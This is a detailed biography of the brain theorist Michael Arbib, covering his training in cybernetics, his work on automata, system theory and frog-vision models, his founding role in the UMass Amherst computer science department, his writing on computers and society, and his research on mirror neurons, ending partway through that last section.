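# Michael Arbib: A Professional Biography

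## Sydney, MIT and the first book, 1940 to 1964

Michael Anthony Arbib (born in England on 28 May 1940) is a mathematician who became a brain theorist and studies how brains work by building mathematical and computational models of them. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, founded the computer science department at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1970, and moved to the University of Southern California in 1986. By his retirement in 2016 he was a professor of six subjects there, from computer science to psychology, according to i3S's *Michael Arbib Brief Curriculum Vitae*. His career joins fields that seldom meet. He trained among the founders of cybernetics and later worked on vision, language and the design of buildings. In *Michael A. Arbib*, a biographical note for the Gifford Lectures archive, Mastin traces all of it to one argument,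 that studying brains improves our understanding of machines and vice versa.

### Cybernetics and its founders

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at MIT, named it in the 1940s after the Greek word for steersman, and his book *Cybernetics* made it famous in 1948. Time's *Science* column reported that thousands of people were trying to get through the mathematics.

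The central idea was feedback. In the governor of a steam engine, two weights spin with the shaft. When the engine runs too fast, they swing outward and close the steam valve a little, which slows the engine. Engineers had known this for well over a century. Wiener proposed that reaching for a glass works by the same kind of loop, in which a person compares where the hand is with where it should be and corrects the movement, and that the same mathematics describes both.

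Wiener was a prodigy who earned his Harvard doctorate at eighteen, according to the dates in IEEE Computer Society's *Norbert Wiener*. His friend Warren McCulloch recalled in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics* that Wiener was a logician who found few jobs in his field and came to practical mathematics through an engineering apprenticeship and ballistics work in the First World War. McCulloch spent part of that war as a seaman learning ropework and semaphore, which he considered his first lessons in topology and communication.

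McCulloch (1898–1969) was a neuropsychiatrist who pursued a philosophical question. Abraham (2002) recounts in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that when a teacher asked him in 1917 what he meant to do with his life, he replied that he wanted to know what a number is, that a man may know it, and what a man is, that he may know a number. He thought mathematicians had dealt with the first half. He pursued the second through epilepsy research, psychiatric training and work in a brain laboratory at Yale. During these years he looked for the smallest possible mental event, a "psychon", which would either happen or not and would imply whatever had caused it. Around 1929 he realised that the impulse of a nerve cell fitted this description. In 1943 he and Walter Pitts, a mathematician twenty-five years younger, developed this idea into a theory.

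### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

Piccinini (2004) points out that biophysicists were already studying networks of nerve cells mathematically in 1943. McCulloch and Pitts were the first to apply logic to the problem, along with the notion of computation that Alan Turing had published a few years earlier.

Their neuron is a drastic simplification. Time moves in steps, and at each step the neuron either fires (1) or stays silent (0). Every input line has a weight. The neuron adds up the weights of the lines that are active, and it fires at the next step if the sum reaches its threshold. (In the 1943 version an inhibitory input simply vetoed firing. Negative weights are the later textbook form.) With two inputs, each of weight 1, the threshold alone decides what the neuron computes:

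| Input A | Input B | Sum | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | fires | fires |

At threshold 2 this is the logical operation AND, and at threshold 1 it is OR. A neuron with a single input of weight −1 and a threshold of 0 fires only when the input is inactive, so it performs the operation NOT. These three operations are enough to express any formula in the logic of true and false statements.

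Memory comes from a loop. Take a neuron with threshold 1, one outside input of weight 1, and a second input of weight 1 that is its own output. Writing $x(t)$ for the neuron and $u(t)$ for the outside input, the rule is

$$x(t+1) = 1 \text{ if } x(t) + u(t) \geq 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the neuron is silent and receives one pulse, the sum is 0 + 1, so it fires at the next step. The outside line is quiet by then, but the neuron's own output supplies the 1 it needs, so it keeps firing indefinitely. Its firing records that a pulse came, but not when. An extra input of weight −2 would switch it off. The idea had reached the popular press by 1948, when Time magazine described groups of neurons in rings as the likely basis of one kind of human memory.

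A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states, whose next state depends on its present state and its input. Any network of McCulloch-Pitts neurons is a finite automaton whose states are its possible firing patterns. A network of $n$ neurons, each on or off, has $2^n$ such patterns (1,024 for ten neurons), and the rule above determines the next pattern from the present pattern and inputs.

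The converse also holds. Any finite automaton can be turned into a network with one neuron for each pairing of a state with an input. The neuron for state $q$ and input $a$ fires just after the automaton, while in $q$, has received $a$. It has a threshold of 2, with a weight of 1 from the line that carries $a$ and a weight of 1 from every neuron whose pairing sends the automaton into $q$. Only one pairing can be active at a time, so the sum reaches 2 exactly when the automaton has just entered $q$ and $a$ arrives. A machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of pulses has two states and two inputs (pulse, no pulse), so four neurons are enough, plus a signal to start them.

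A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape on which it can write and read back. Without one, a finite automaton cannot do some simple jobs, such as checking that a text of any length has as many closing brackets as opening ones, because the count can exceed its number of states. McCulloch and Pitts meant the last part of their paper to show that their nets were equivalent to Turing machines, according to Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, and McCulloch later described the work as "treating the brain as a Turing machine". Strictly, the equivalence holds only if the net has a tape, because a finite net on its own is a finite automaton.

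### From Sydney to MIT

Arbib's parents took the family to New Zealand when he was seven and on to Australia when he was nine. He attended the Scots College in Sydney and then the University of Sydney, where he graduated in 1960 with honours in pure mathematics and the University Medal. His interests had already moved beyond the syllabus, and his honours thesis dealt with the three kinds of object described above. The *Journal of the ACM*, a leading computer science journal, published the work in 1961, when he was in his early twenties, as a nine-page paper titled "Turing Machines, Finite Automata and Neural Nets".

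At MIT he could meet the people behind that literature. McCulloch had headed a neurophysiology group in the Research Laboratory of Electronics there since 1952. The introduction to Brodey and McCulloch's *The Biological Sciences* describes him as a psychiatrist, philosopher and poet who preferred to call himself "an experimental epistemologist". Wiener was also at MIT, and many short biographies, such as The Information Philosopher's *Michael Arbib*, state that Arbib took his doctorate under him.

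Academic genealogies disagree about who advised Arbib. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Michael Anthony Arbib* page lists only Henry P. McKean Jr. The *Michael A. Arbib* page on Neurotree, an academic family tree for neuroscientists, lists Wiener and McCulloch but not McKean. Both sites accept additions from the public, so neither is conclusive on its own. Biographies that draw on Anderson and Rosenfeld's *Interview with Michael A. Arbib*, an oral history from September 1993, name Wiener and McKean as advisers and say he also worked with McCulloch. This is probably close to the truth, but it doesn't establish who supervised the thesis.

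The dates are weak evidence for McKean. Wiener gave up his professorship in 1960 according to the IEEE Computer Society, or in 1959 according to his obituary in The Times, *Men, Machines and Mathematics*, so he was already emeritus when Arbib arrived. But retired professors do advise students. The subject of the thesis is better evidence, if the thesis is what it appears to be.

It was very probably Arbib's *Hitting and martingale characterizations of one-dimensional diffusions* (1964). MIT's library catalogues this as a technical report, not a dissertation, so the identification rests on the date, the subject and the adviser's name. USC Dornsife's *A summary of One-Dimensional Diffusions* (2023) defines a diffusion as a random process that moves along an interval without jumps and has the strong Markov property. This property means that the process's future depends on where it is now and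 not on how it got there, even when "now" is a random time, such as when it first reaches a given point. That time is called the hitting time of the point. A martingale is a process whose expected future value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

The two notions work well together. Take Brownian motion, the simplest diffusion, start it at 3, and ask how likely it is to reach 10 before it reaches 0. Call the probability $p$. Brownian motion is a martingale, so its expected value on first reaching either end must still be 3:

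$$10p + 0(1-p) = 3, \text{ hence } p = 0.3.$$

Characterising a process means finding a list of properties that no other process shares. The French mathematician Paul Lévy had characterised Brownian motion as the only process that starts at 0, has continuous paths and is a martingale, and whose square minus the elapsed time is also a martingale. Arbib wanted similar characterisations of one-dimensional diffusions in general.

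This work was not about brains. Hitting times of one-dimensional diffusions were McKean's speciality, though Wiener had worked on related mathematics and gave Brownian motion its first rigorous treatment in the 1920s. Pitman and Yor, in *Hitting, occupation and inverse local times of one-dimensional diffusions*, credit the first discussion of the basic relations to McKean and the Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô. McKean was only nine years older than Arbib and had studied at Princeton under the probabilist William Feller, according to Wikipedia's *Henry McKean*. A journal version of Arbib's work came out in 1965, and Denzel (1966) cited it in *The hitting characteristics of a strong Markov process*. Arbib was McKean's student in the ordinary sense of the word, and Wiener's only in a loose sense.

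The laboratory that issued the diffusions report also housed McCulloch's group, and Abraham counts Arbib among McCulloch's students. McCulloch was good to young researchers. Jack Cowan, a Scottish researcher who came to MIT in 1958 and didn't fit the group he had joined, asked McCulloch in early 1960 to take him in. Cowan told Husbands and Holland that under McCulloch he moved from thinking about automata towards thinking about the nervous system. Arbib's interests shifted in much the same way. Turing called McCulloch a charlatan after a visit in 1949 because of his grand manner of speaking, but Arbib's regard for him lasted. More than thirty years after McCulloch's death, Arbib published a 24-page essay on him, *Warren McCulloch's Search for the Logic of the Nervous System* (2000).

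### *Brains, Machines, and Mathematics*

In the summer of 1962, before finishing his doctorate, Arbib gave a course of lectures back in Sydney, at the University of New South Wales. The lectures became his first book, which McGraw-Hill published in 1964. Arts and Mind Lab's *Q&A* and most other sources give that date, but a reading list from the ANU School of Cybernetics gives 1962, the year of the lectures.

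*Brains, Machines, and Mathematics* is a short primer. It begins with neural nets, finite automata and Turing machines, the material of the honours thesis, then covers error correction and feedback, and ends with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Around 1960 some philosophers were using the theorem to argue that a mind cannot be a machine, and readers needed the mathematics to judge the argument. The theorem states that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, leaves some true statements without a proof. A quick way to show this uses Turing machines. Suppose the axioms proved every true statement of the form "this machine never halts", and no false ones. We could then settle whether any given machine halts by running it while searching through all proofs for one that it never halts. One of the two must succeed. Turing had shown that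 no such general method exists, so some of those true statements have no proof.

Mastin reports that Arbib did not consider the brain a computer in the current technological sense. It was still worth studying alongside computers, and the book's title includes mathematics with both.

The book appeared in Chinese, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish translations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the few in his field then trying to work out how a mind could be a mechanism, later recalled it as "very helpful in clearing away some of the fog". The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces the passage.

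Jacob Bronowski, the mathematician and writer on science, reviewed the book in *Scientific American* in June 1964 and asked whether cybernetics had lived up to its early promise. It was a fair question sixteen years after Wiener's book, and the evidence from brain physiology was poor. In 1951 Donald MacKay, a British physicist, had spent a year in McCulloch's laboratory testing a theory of how the brain recognises shapes and musical chords. His results went against the mechanism that McCulloch and Pitts had proposed. Husbands and Holland recount that MacKay and McCulloch then calculated how much information a connection between nerve cells could carry, and found that a code based on the timing between impulses would be more efficient than an on-off code. McCulloch took all this cheerfully, as a sign that his theories were testable. But his colleague Jerome Lettvin, whom Piccinini quotes,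 judged that neurobiologists largely ignored the 1943 theory and that the people it inspired went into artificial intelligence instead. The *Introduction to Volume I* of McCulloch's collected works calls the theory "certainly wrong", but fruitful in the way that Bohr's model of the atom was.

The claims in Arbib's first chapters were more certain than the physiology. It is a theorem that a net of threshold neurons is a finite automaton, and this remains true however real nerve cells behave. Arbib spent most of the following decades on the separate question of whether we can learn much about brains from it.

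Wiener died in Stockholm on 18 March 1964, before Bronowski's review appeared. Arbib, then 23, wrote an obituary of him with Cowan, which the ANU School of Cybernetics still makes available. Arbib and Cowan had stayed close after MIT, and Arbib's first post after his doctorate was a research fellowship with Cowan at Imperial College London. He then lectured around Europe and the Soviet Union, taught for a term in Sydney, and went on to Stanford.

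## Stanford and the computer science department at UMass Amherst, 1964 to 1986

Arbib arrived at Stanford in about 1965. USC's *Michael A. Arbib papers*, the guide to his archive in Los Angeles, lists his doctorate in 1963, five years at Stanford and a move to Massachusetts in 1970, which leaves two years unaccounted for. He spent them on the fellowship with Jack Cowan in London, the lecture tour and the term of teaching in Sydney. The tour led to a 24-page survey of cybernetics in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, which *Behavioral Science* published in 1966. Soviet ideologues had denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but it had official support by the time Arbib visited.

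The sources also differ on his rank. The USC guide lists him as an assistant professor for all five years. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's history of the department, he was an associate professor of electrical engineering when the university recruited him. A promotion at Stanford may explain the difference. The guide simplifies in any case, because he started there as a postdoctoral researcher with Rudolf Kalman. Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer and mathematician, was already well known for the Kalman filter, a method of estimating the state of a system, such as a spacecraft's position and speed, from noisy measurements.

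### One mathematics for automata and control systems

Before he got to Stanford, Arbib had already written the paper that connected his field, automata theory, with Kalman's, control theory. "Automata theory and control theory: a rapprochement" dates from his London fellowship and came out in the control journal *Automatica* in 1966. Control engineers dealt with quantities that vary smoothly, such as the speed of an engine, while automata theorists dealt with machines that jump between separate states. System theory, the mathematics of how a system's inputs, internal state and outputs relate over time, covers both.

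A linear system in discrete time follows the rule

$$x(t+1) = Fx(t) + Gu(t),$$

where the state $x$ is a list of numbers, $u$ is the input, and $F$ and $G$ are fixed matrices. A finite automaton follows the rule

$$q(t+1) = \delta(q(t), u(t)),$$

where $q$ is one of finitely many states and $\delta$ can be any table of next states. In each case the present state and input are enough to compute the next state, so the state contains everything about the past that still matters.

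For the linear case, take a cart on a frictionless track. Its state is its position $p$ and velocity $v$, and the input is a push that changes the velocity:

$$p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), \qquad v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).$$

The cart starts at rest at position 0. A push of 5 gives it velocity 5, and one step later it is at position 5. If the second push is −5, the cart is at rest when it gets there. In general, a first push of $p$ and a second of $v - p$ bring the cart to position $p$ with velocity $v$, so two pushes can bring it to any state.

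The example automaton is a counter with states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each pulse moves it up by one, or from 3 back to 0. Starting at 0, the inputs pulse, pulse, no pulse, pulse take it to 1, 2, 2 and 3. Pulses can take it to every state here too.

Now suppose an observer sees only part of what is going on. The cart's speedometer shows its velocity but not its position. Two carts at positions 0 and 100 with the same velocity will always give identical readings if they receive the same pushes, so we can drop position from the model and predict every reading with $v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)$. On the counter, a lamp is lit in states 1 and 3 and dark in states 0 and 2. A pulse takes 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, which are both lit, so whatever pulses follow, the observer can't tell 0 from 2, or 1 from 3. Merging each pair gives a two-state machine that tracks whether the number of pulses is odd or even.

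The same procedure works in both fields. It discards the states that no input can reach, then merges those that no experiment can distinguish. The result is the smallest system with the given behaviour. Any two smallest automata with the same behaviour differ only in the names of their states, and any two smallest linear systems with the same behaviour differ only in their coordinates. The linear case needs algebra because nobody can check its infinitely many states one by one. For the cart, the columns $G = (0,1)$ and $FG = (1,1)$ point in different directions, which proves that pushes can reach every state.

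For brain research, this means that an experimenter who records only stimuli and responses can at best recover the smallest system that would produce those responses, and the real brain may contain much more.

At Stanford, Arbib, Kalman and the control theorist Peter Falb wrote *Topics in Mathematical System Theory* (1969), which covered control theory, automata theory and Kalman's algebraic treatment of linear systems, but treated automata and linear systems in separate parts. In the 1970s Arbib and Ernest Manes, a mathematician at Amherst, used category theory to look for proofs that would cover both.

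A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for following one arrow by another. The arrows are functions in the category of sets and linear maps, the functions that matrices represent, in the category of vector spaces. If we define a machine, its reachable states and its smallest version purely in terms of arrows, a single proof applies to automata when we read the arrows as functions and to linear systems when we read them as linear maps. The definitions also cover machines that work on branching inputs. To evaluate (2 + 3) × 4, such a machine computes 5 on one branch, has 4 on the other, and multiplies them. The method is a lot to learn for a reader who needs only one of these cases. Arbib and Manes taught it in a textbook, *Arrows, Structures, and Functors* (1975).

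### The making of the department

Arbib's curricula vitae say that he founded the department in 1970, and the short one from i3S says he also founded the doctoral program that year. The USC guide calls him "founding chairman". The Intelligent Servosystems Laboratory's earlier *Biography* (1996) says only that he became chairman. The university's history gives a longer account.

Computing came to Amherst in the early 1960s because the chemists needed it. In September 1964 the university appointed J.A.N. Lee to head a computer science program, and the trustees approved a master's degree in June 1965. Lee called it one of the first separate computer science programs in the country. Caxton Foster, who joined soon afterwards, guided the development of a time-sharing system, which lets many people use one computer at once from their own terminals. The system, called UMASS (Unlimited Machine Access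 from Scattered Sites), was running by 1967. The program was practical and aimed at industry, and the faculty's first proposal for a doctorate failed because it did not emphasize research enough.

Lee stepped down in November 1969. Conrad Wogrin, who ran the computing centre, became acting head and looked for somebody who could get a second proposal approved. He chose Arbib, who took over the program in September 1970, at the age of thirty.

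Arbib began by meeting everyone on campus with an interest in computer science. He then built the proposal on three themes: systems, which was the existing strength of Lee and Foster; theory of computation, which was close to his own early work; and cybernetics, by which he meant brain theory and artificial intelligence. Wogrin and Mort Appley, the dean of the graduate school, helped get the proposal through the administration. In January 1972 the trustees approved the doctorate and turned the program into a Department of Computer and Information Science, known as COINS.

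So there was no department in 1970, and the CVs give the date of Arbib's arrival. He was "founding chair" in the sense that he was the department's first chair and the main designer of its doctoral program. He did not start computer science at Amherst, as several of his eight colleagues on the 1972 faculty list, including Lee, Foster and Wogrin, had been there before him. But the earlier group had tried and failed to establish a doctoral program, and the cybernetics theme reflects his influence. The new program included brain theory in one of its three main divisions, which was unusual for a computer science doctorate and let him do his own research at Amherst.

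The department was small at first, with grants of $169,588 in the 1973 fiscal year. Suad Alagic received its first doctorate in February 1974, and Robert Graham succeeded Arbib as chair in September 1975. By 1980 the department had 12 faculty, 90 graduate students and 80 undergraduates, and its grant income had reached $665,608, nearly four times the 1973 figure, or roughly double after inflation. Much of that growth came under Graham, who also set up the undergraduate major. The university describes the department's expansion in the 1980s under Edward Riseman as phenomenal. Arbib called the department "one of the 20 departments in the top 10".

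After 1975 he stayed on as a professor. He established the Laboratory for Perceptual Robotics, which worked on robots that sense what they handle, and was a founding member of the Center for Systems Neuroscience. The center existed by 1976, when he listed it as an affiliation, and USC holds his file on a 1983 proposal for it to two federal funding agencies. The university credits the laboratory, the center and its Cognitive Science Program with making the department a meeting point between disciplines. He left for Los Angeles in the late summer of 1986.

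The department's most famous work is by Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton. The two received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2025. UMass Amherst's *Timeline of Research Breakthroughs* credits them with developing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the consequences of its decisions. The learning methods are their work, but Arbib had a part in how the research began. In the late 1970s he led, with William Kilmer, one of the original nine faculty, and the neuroscientist Nico Spinelli, the project that brought Barto to Amherst as a postdoctoral researcher. The project aimed to assess the Air Force scientist Harry Klopf's theory that individual nerve cells, like animals, act to get more of some things and less of others. Sutton then joined as a graduate student. Few computer science departments of the time would have housed such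 a project, but Arbib had spent years making a department that would support this kind of research.

### Man-machine symbiosis

While building the department, Arbib also began to speak and write for the public about what computers would do to society. His usual theme was man-machine symbiosis, a phrase that goes back to the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. Licklider borrowed "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close union. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he wrote that no such partnership between people and computers existed yet, and hoped that brains and machines would soon be "coupled together very tightly".

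Arbib published two essays in *The American Scholar*, a magazine for general readers, in 1972 and 1973. The ANU School of Cybernetics still assigns the second, a 17-page piece on man-machine symbiosis and the evolution of human freedom. In October 1973 the California radio station KPFA broadcast a talk of his under the title *Intelligent machines: partner or master?*

He gave the technical version in *Artificial Intelligence: Cooperative Computation and Man–Machine Symbiosis* (1976). AI researchers were then concentrating on how to represent knowledge in a program. Arbib expected them to pay more attention to learning and to "cooperative computation", in which many units work on a problem together. He also saw people working with AI as a case of cooperative computation, with AI supplying specialised packets of intelligence to add to their own. This required information to pass quickly and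 easily between person and machine, and he argued that we could not build such interfaces without a better understanding of human intelligence. Computer science therefore had a practical need for brain research, which was also the reasoning behind his department.

Arbib wrote about the social side of computing in a textbook with Jonathan V. Post, *Computers and the cybernetic society* (1977). The second edition, *Computers and the Cybernetic Society* (1984), covers data banks, simulation, automation and war, and has a section called "A Brain for Planet Earth", on linking regional simulations into global networks. Arbib discussed many of the same subjects on 27 June 1978 in two lectures at Portland State University in Oregon. The morning lecture, *Environmental Simulation and Long-Term Planning*, was about the need to plan in a world of complex technology and limited resources. The afternoon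 lecture, *Participation and Alienation in Large Democracies*, was about what it would be like to live as a citizen in a society that planned by computer. He described his politics as somewhat left of centre and told the audience to look for his mistakes.

### Data banks and the law

Arbib's first worry was the records that the government kept on citizens. A Senate subcommittee had counted 858 data banks in federal agencies. Of these, 457 had no explicit basis in law and 29 held derogatory information about citizens, most of whom did not know the records existed. The Privacy Act of 1974 gave people the right to see and correct federal records and restricted transfers between agencies. Arbib thought it a step in the right direction but pointed out that the small print on the income tax form allowed the government to pass the information to any federal agency and to some foreign governments.

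He argued that accurate records could do as much harm as false ones, and gave an example from his own life. He had once taken money from the Chinese consul on a station platform in Copenhagen. Ten years earlier, that fact in a file could have cost him a security clearance. He had lent a Chinese diplomat the price of dinner on the train, and the consul was paying him back, but he could not have explained this if he had not known about the file. (The transcript dates this to 1956, when Arbib was a schoolboy of about sixteen in Australia. 1965, soon after his travels in Eastern Europe, seems more likely.) Harmless facts could also look bad in combination, such as sitting next to a gangster on a plane, standing behind another in a bank queue, and shopping at a supermarket that buys its tomatoes from a third.

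Arbib proposed that the law should state what each data bank is for, strictly limit transfers of data, and require a log of every transfer, so that a person could trace an error everywhere it had spread. A friend of his had been refused a credit card because of a namesake's unpaid debts. The friend went to court and got the record corrected, but he had no way to find out which other companies had received the incorrect version.

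Rules like these do little good if nobody can tell whether a program obeys them. An official given a listing of a hundred thousand instructions has to trust the programmer. Arbib wanted programmers to keep, alongside the code, a precise statement of what each program should do, and to write the code so that an inspector could check it against that statement. The inspectors would be "district computer attorneys", with a law degree and a master's in systems programming. Turing's result on halting implies that no general method can check every program, but the inspectors would not need one because they would only check programs designed for inspection.

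### Who sets the goals

Arbib rejected two ways of governing by computer. In "push-button democracy", the newsreader Walter Cronkite would explain the issues on television every evening, viewers would vote on their home computers, and Cronkite would close by announcing the ten new laws they had passed. Arbib objected that nobody could learn enough to vote sensibly on so much. At the other extreme, experts with good simulations would decide everything. He answered that "planners can work towards publicly defined goals, but cannot set them". In an energy crisis, for example, a computer can help a country burn as little fuel as possible or secure as much of the world's fuel as it can, but the choice between those goals is political.

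The political theorist Sheldon Wolin had just attacked this approach in the *New York Review of Books*. He feared that systems analysis would produce a constitution without citizens, the same everywhere and unaffected by history. Arbib replied that a good analyst treats a country's history, resources and preferences as part of the problem. The danger, he said, was in applying a formula without thinking. One of his examples was baby formula, which companies had sold as powder in poor countries where mothers had only impure water to mix it with. He also thought that computers could "mass-produce individuality", since a program can fit a car or a welfare payment to one person as easily as it can apply a standard rule. This answers Wolin's complaint about uniformity but does less to answer his complaint about control, because somebody still has to decide which preferences go into the program,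 and the tailoring requires the detailed personal records that Arbib had warned about earlier that afternoon.

He also saw that a public can set its goals badly. His example was a wish that mankind should never have another day of unhappiness. The "all-knowing uncaring computers" fulfill it by starting a nuclear war that leaves nobody alive by nightfall. Wiener had made the same point with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a talisman grants wishes literally. Wiener was concerned with instructions to machines, whereas Arbib was thinking mainly of elections, where people vote for a plan, experts sincerely try to carry it out, and only several years later does everyone discover that nobody wanted the result. His remedy was feedback. Politicians should turn public wishes into policies, find out how people like the results, and repeat the process.

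To make the loop work, Arbib wanted citizens to have access to the planners' programs. Someone who read about a new plan in the newspaper could go to a terminal, run part of the model, and report that it gave ridiculous results. The proposal is good, but it is open to his own objection to push-button democracy, that people don't have the time. Arbib admitted that most people would never bother, but thought it would reassure them that somebody could. In practice, journalists or campaign groups would probably do the checking.

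He expected communication to cost more than computers, but he thought packet switching, which sends text in short bursts so that many users can share a line, would make typed messages almost free. He foresaw people reading the newspaper on a screen at breakfast, each having put together their own from favourite columnists and hometown gossip. He thought video would stay so expensive to transmit that people would go to the library for a cassette.

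## Models of the brain at UMass and USC, from frog vision to human language

While he was setting up the department at Amherst, Arbib published *The Metaphorical Brain* (1972), an introduction to brain theory that lays out the approach he has followed ever since. The title refers to two metaphors. One is that people are machines, so ideas from computing and control can help explain them. The other is that people are animals, so we can learn about the human brain by studying simpler brains first. The book also treats perception as preparation for action. A frog needs to know where the flies are and what might eat it, but it can do without a complete inner picture of its pond.

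### Schemas

Arbib analysed behaviour in terms of schemas, units of perception, action or knowledge that compete and cooperate to produce it. When a person picks up a coffee mug, for example, one perceptual schema locates the mug and passes its position to a motor schema for reaching. Another determines the size and angle of the handle and passes these to a motor schema for shaping the hand. The two pairs run at the same time, so the fingers start to open while the arm is still moving towards the mug.

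Each active schema has an activity level, which works roughly like a degree of confidence. At Amherst, Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman built a program called VISIONS that interpreted photographs of houses this way. A blue patch at the top of a picture might be sky or a painted wall, and each interpretation lowers the other's level. If the patch below looks like a roof, that raises the level of "sky" above the roof and "house" beneath it. After several rounds, a consistent set of interpretations remains, although no single schema has interpreted the whole picture.

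Schemas relate to neurons roughly as a programming language relates to machine code. Arbib expected findings at each level to correct models at the other, as happened in work on toads. The German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert found that toads with damage to a region called the pretectum snap at large moving objects that they would normally flee. The better analysis is that one part of the brain triggers snapping at anything that moves, and the pretectum suppresses this when the object is big. The more obvious analysis, in which one schema recognises prey and triggers approach and another recognises predators and triggers escape, implies that a toad with damage to the second schema would ignore predators. Healthy toads would behave the same way under either analysis, so observing them could not have shown which was right.

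### How a frog chooses between two flies

McCulloch, Pitts, Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana had shown in 1959 that some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving objects. This explains how a frog detects a fly, but not what it does when there are two. If both signals drove the muscles together, the frog would snap at the empty space between the flies, but it usually snaps at one of them and sometimes at neither.

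Richard Didday, Arbib's doctoral student at Stanford, modelled the choice in about 1970. In his network, a layer of cells maps what the frog sees, and the activity at each point measures how fly-like the stimulus there is. Each point also has an inhibitory cell, which adds up the activity everywhere else and suppresses its own point by a corresponding amount. A strong signal therefore suppresses a weak one more than the weak one suppresses it.

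A simplified version, much cruder than Didday's, needs only two numbers. At every step each signal loses half of the other, and neither can fall below zero:

$$x(t+1) = \max\left(0,\; x(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}y(t)\right), \qquad y(t+1) = \max\left(0,\; y(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}x(t)\right).$$

Signals of 1.0 and 0.8 fall to 0.6 and 0.3, then to 0.45 and 0. The signals then stop changing, and the frog snaps at the first fly without any cell having compared the two.

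This works because, as long as both signals are above zero, each step halves their sum and multiplies their difference by 1.5. If the signals are unequal, the difference eventually reaches the sum, and the weaker signal is then zero. Equal signals both shrink toward zero. Signals of 1.0 and 0.98 take five steps to separate, and the stronger one is left at only about 0.11. If snapping requires a stronger signal than that, the frog sits still, as real frogs sometimes do.

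In Didday's network, the flies stay in view and the winner keeps suppressing everything else, so a better fly that appears later may get no response. Didday added cells that respond to sudden changes and can restart the competition.

In 1977, Arbib and the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari generalised the model. They replaced Didday's many inhibitory cells with a single one that adds up the activity of the whole layer and suppresses every point equally, while each point excites itself. This made the network simple enough for them to prove when it would settle on one winner. They also applied the mathematics to depth perception, where cells that represent different depths in the same direction compete. Cells that represent similar depths in neighbouring directions cooperate, because most surfaces are continuous.

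The proofs show that a network can choose without a central controller. Physiological evidence is needed to determine whether frogs choose this way, and Arbib's group worked on the frog and toad brain for decades. They called their growing family of models *Rana computatrix*, the frog that computes.

### Schemas that belong to a society

In the autumn of 1983 Arbib and Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, gave the Gifford Lectures in natural theology at the University of Edinburgh. They published them as *The Construction of Reality* (1986), which Mastin describes as extending schema theory to both individual and social knowledge. A schema is in one person's head, but nobody knows the whole of English law or of a religion, so Arbib and Hesse proposed that communities have social schemas. A child meets these only through what other people do, say and write, and builds a personal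 version of them. The social schema changes as its members' versions change. Hesse was a Christian and Arbib was not a believer, but they could agree that religions are social schemas.

The book also discusses free will, in a chapter written mainly by Hesse. Some people hope that quantum chance in the brain leaves room for free will. Hesse thought chance might be necessary but could not be enough, since it is "just as difficult to ascribe responsibility to quantum jumps" as to predetermined states. Dennett, the philosopher who had liked Arbib's first book, had suggested that chance supplies some of the considerations and reason then decides among them. The chapter's objection is that this only moves the problem back a step, to how the person decided which considerations to admit. The Information Philosopher replies that the chapter undervalues Dennett's idea of confining chance to the stage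 where options arise. That idea protects the reasoning from chance, but it doesn't explain how the person decides which considerations to admit.

### Los Angeles

Arbib moved to USC in 1986, where he founded the Center for Neural Engineering and was its first director. He then started the USC Brain Project, which worked on neuroinformatics, the building of databases and software for brain research. The project, which USC also calls the Human Brain Project, began in the 1990s, long before the European project of the same name. Its products included the Brain Operation Database, which links models to the experiments that support or test them. A model of grasping, for example, may depend on recordings from a dozen laboratories, and readers need to know which results it does and doesn't explain.

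He edited *The Handbook of Brain Theory and Neural Networks* (1995, second edition 2003), a large reference work that ranges from single neurons to engineering applications. The first edition includes articles on the cerebellum and one by Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio on convolutional networks, a combination few other books of the time would have had. Convolutional networks were the method behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

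Arbib and the neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous edited *Who Needs Emotions? The Brain Meets the Robot* (2005). In his own chapter, "Beware the Passionate Robot", Arbib noted that human emotions sometimes have unfortunate effects and saw no reason to assume that a robot's would always be helpful. Most of the chapter is about how emotions evolved from basic drives such as hunger and fear. He then asked whether a robot could have emotions that bear no resemblance to ours, which would make the warning more serious because people would find it hard to predict what the robot might do.

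### Mirror neurons

By the early 1990s Arbib had moved from studying snapping in frogs to studying grasping in monkeys. His collaborators included Giacomo Rizzolatti, whose laboratory in Parma recorded from single cells in area F5 of the macaque brain, a region that helps to prepare hand and mouth movements. Most F5 cells fire for a whole action, such as grasping or tearing, rather than for the separate movements within it. The Parma group discovered that some of them, known as mirror neurons, also fire when the monkey merely watches somebody else perform a similar action.

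*Language within our grasp* (Rizzolatti and Arbib, 1998) describes one such cell. It fired when the experimenter grasped a piece of food, stopped as the experimenter moved the food towards the monkey, and fired again when the monkey grasped it. The cell also fired when the monkey grasped food in the dark, so it wasn't responding only to the sight of a hand. It did not fire when the experimenter picked up the food with a tool. Some mirror neurons respond only to a grip between thumb and index finger, while others respond to the sight of any kind of grasp.

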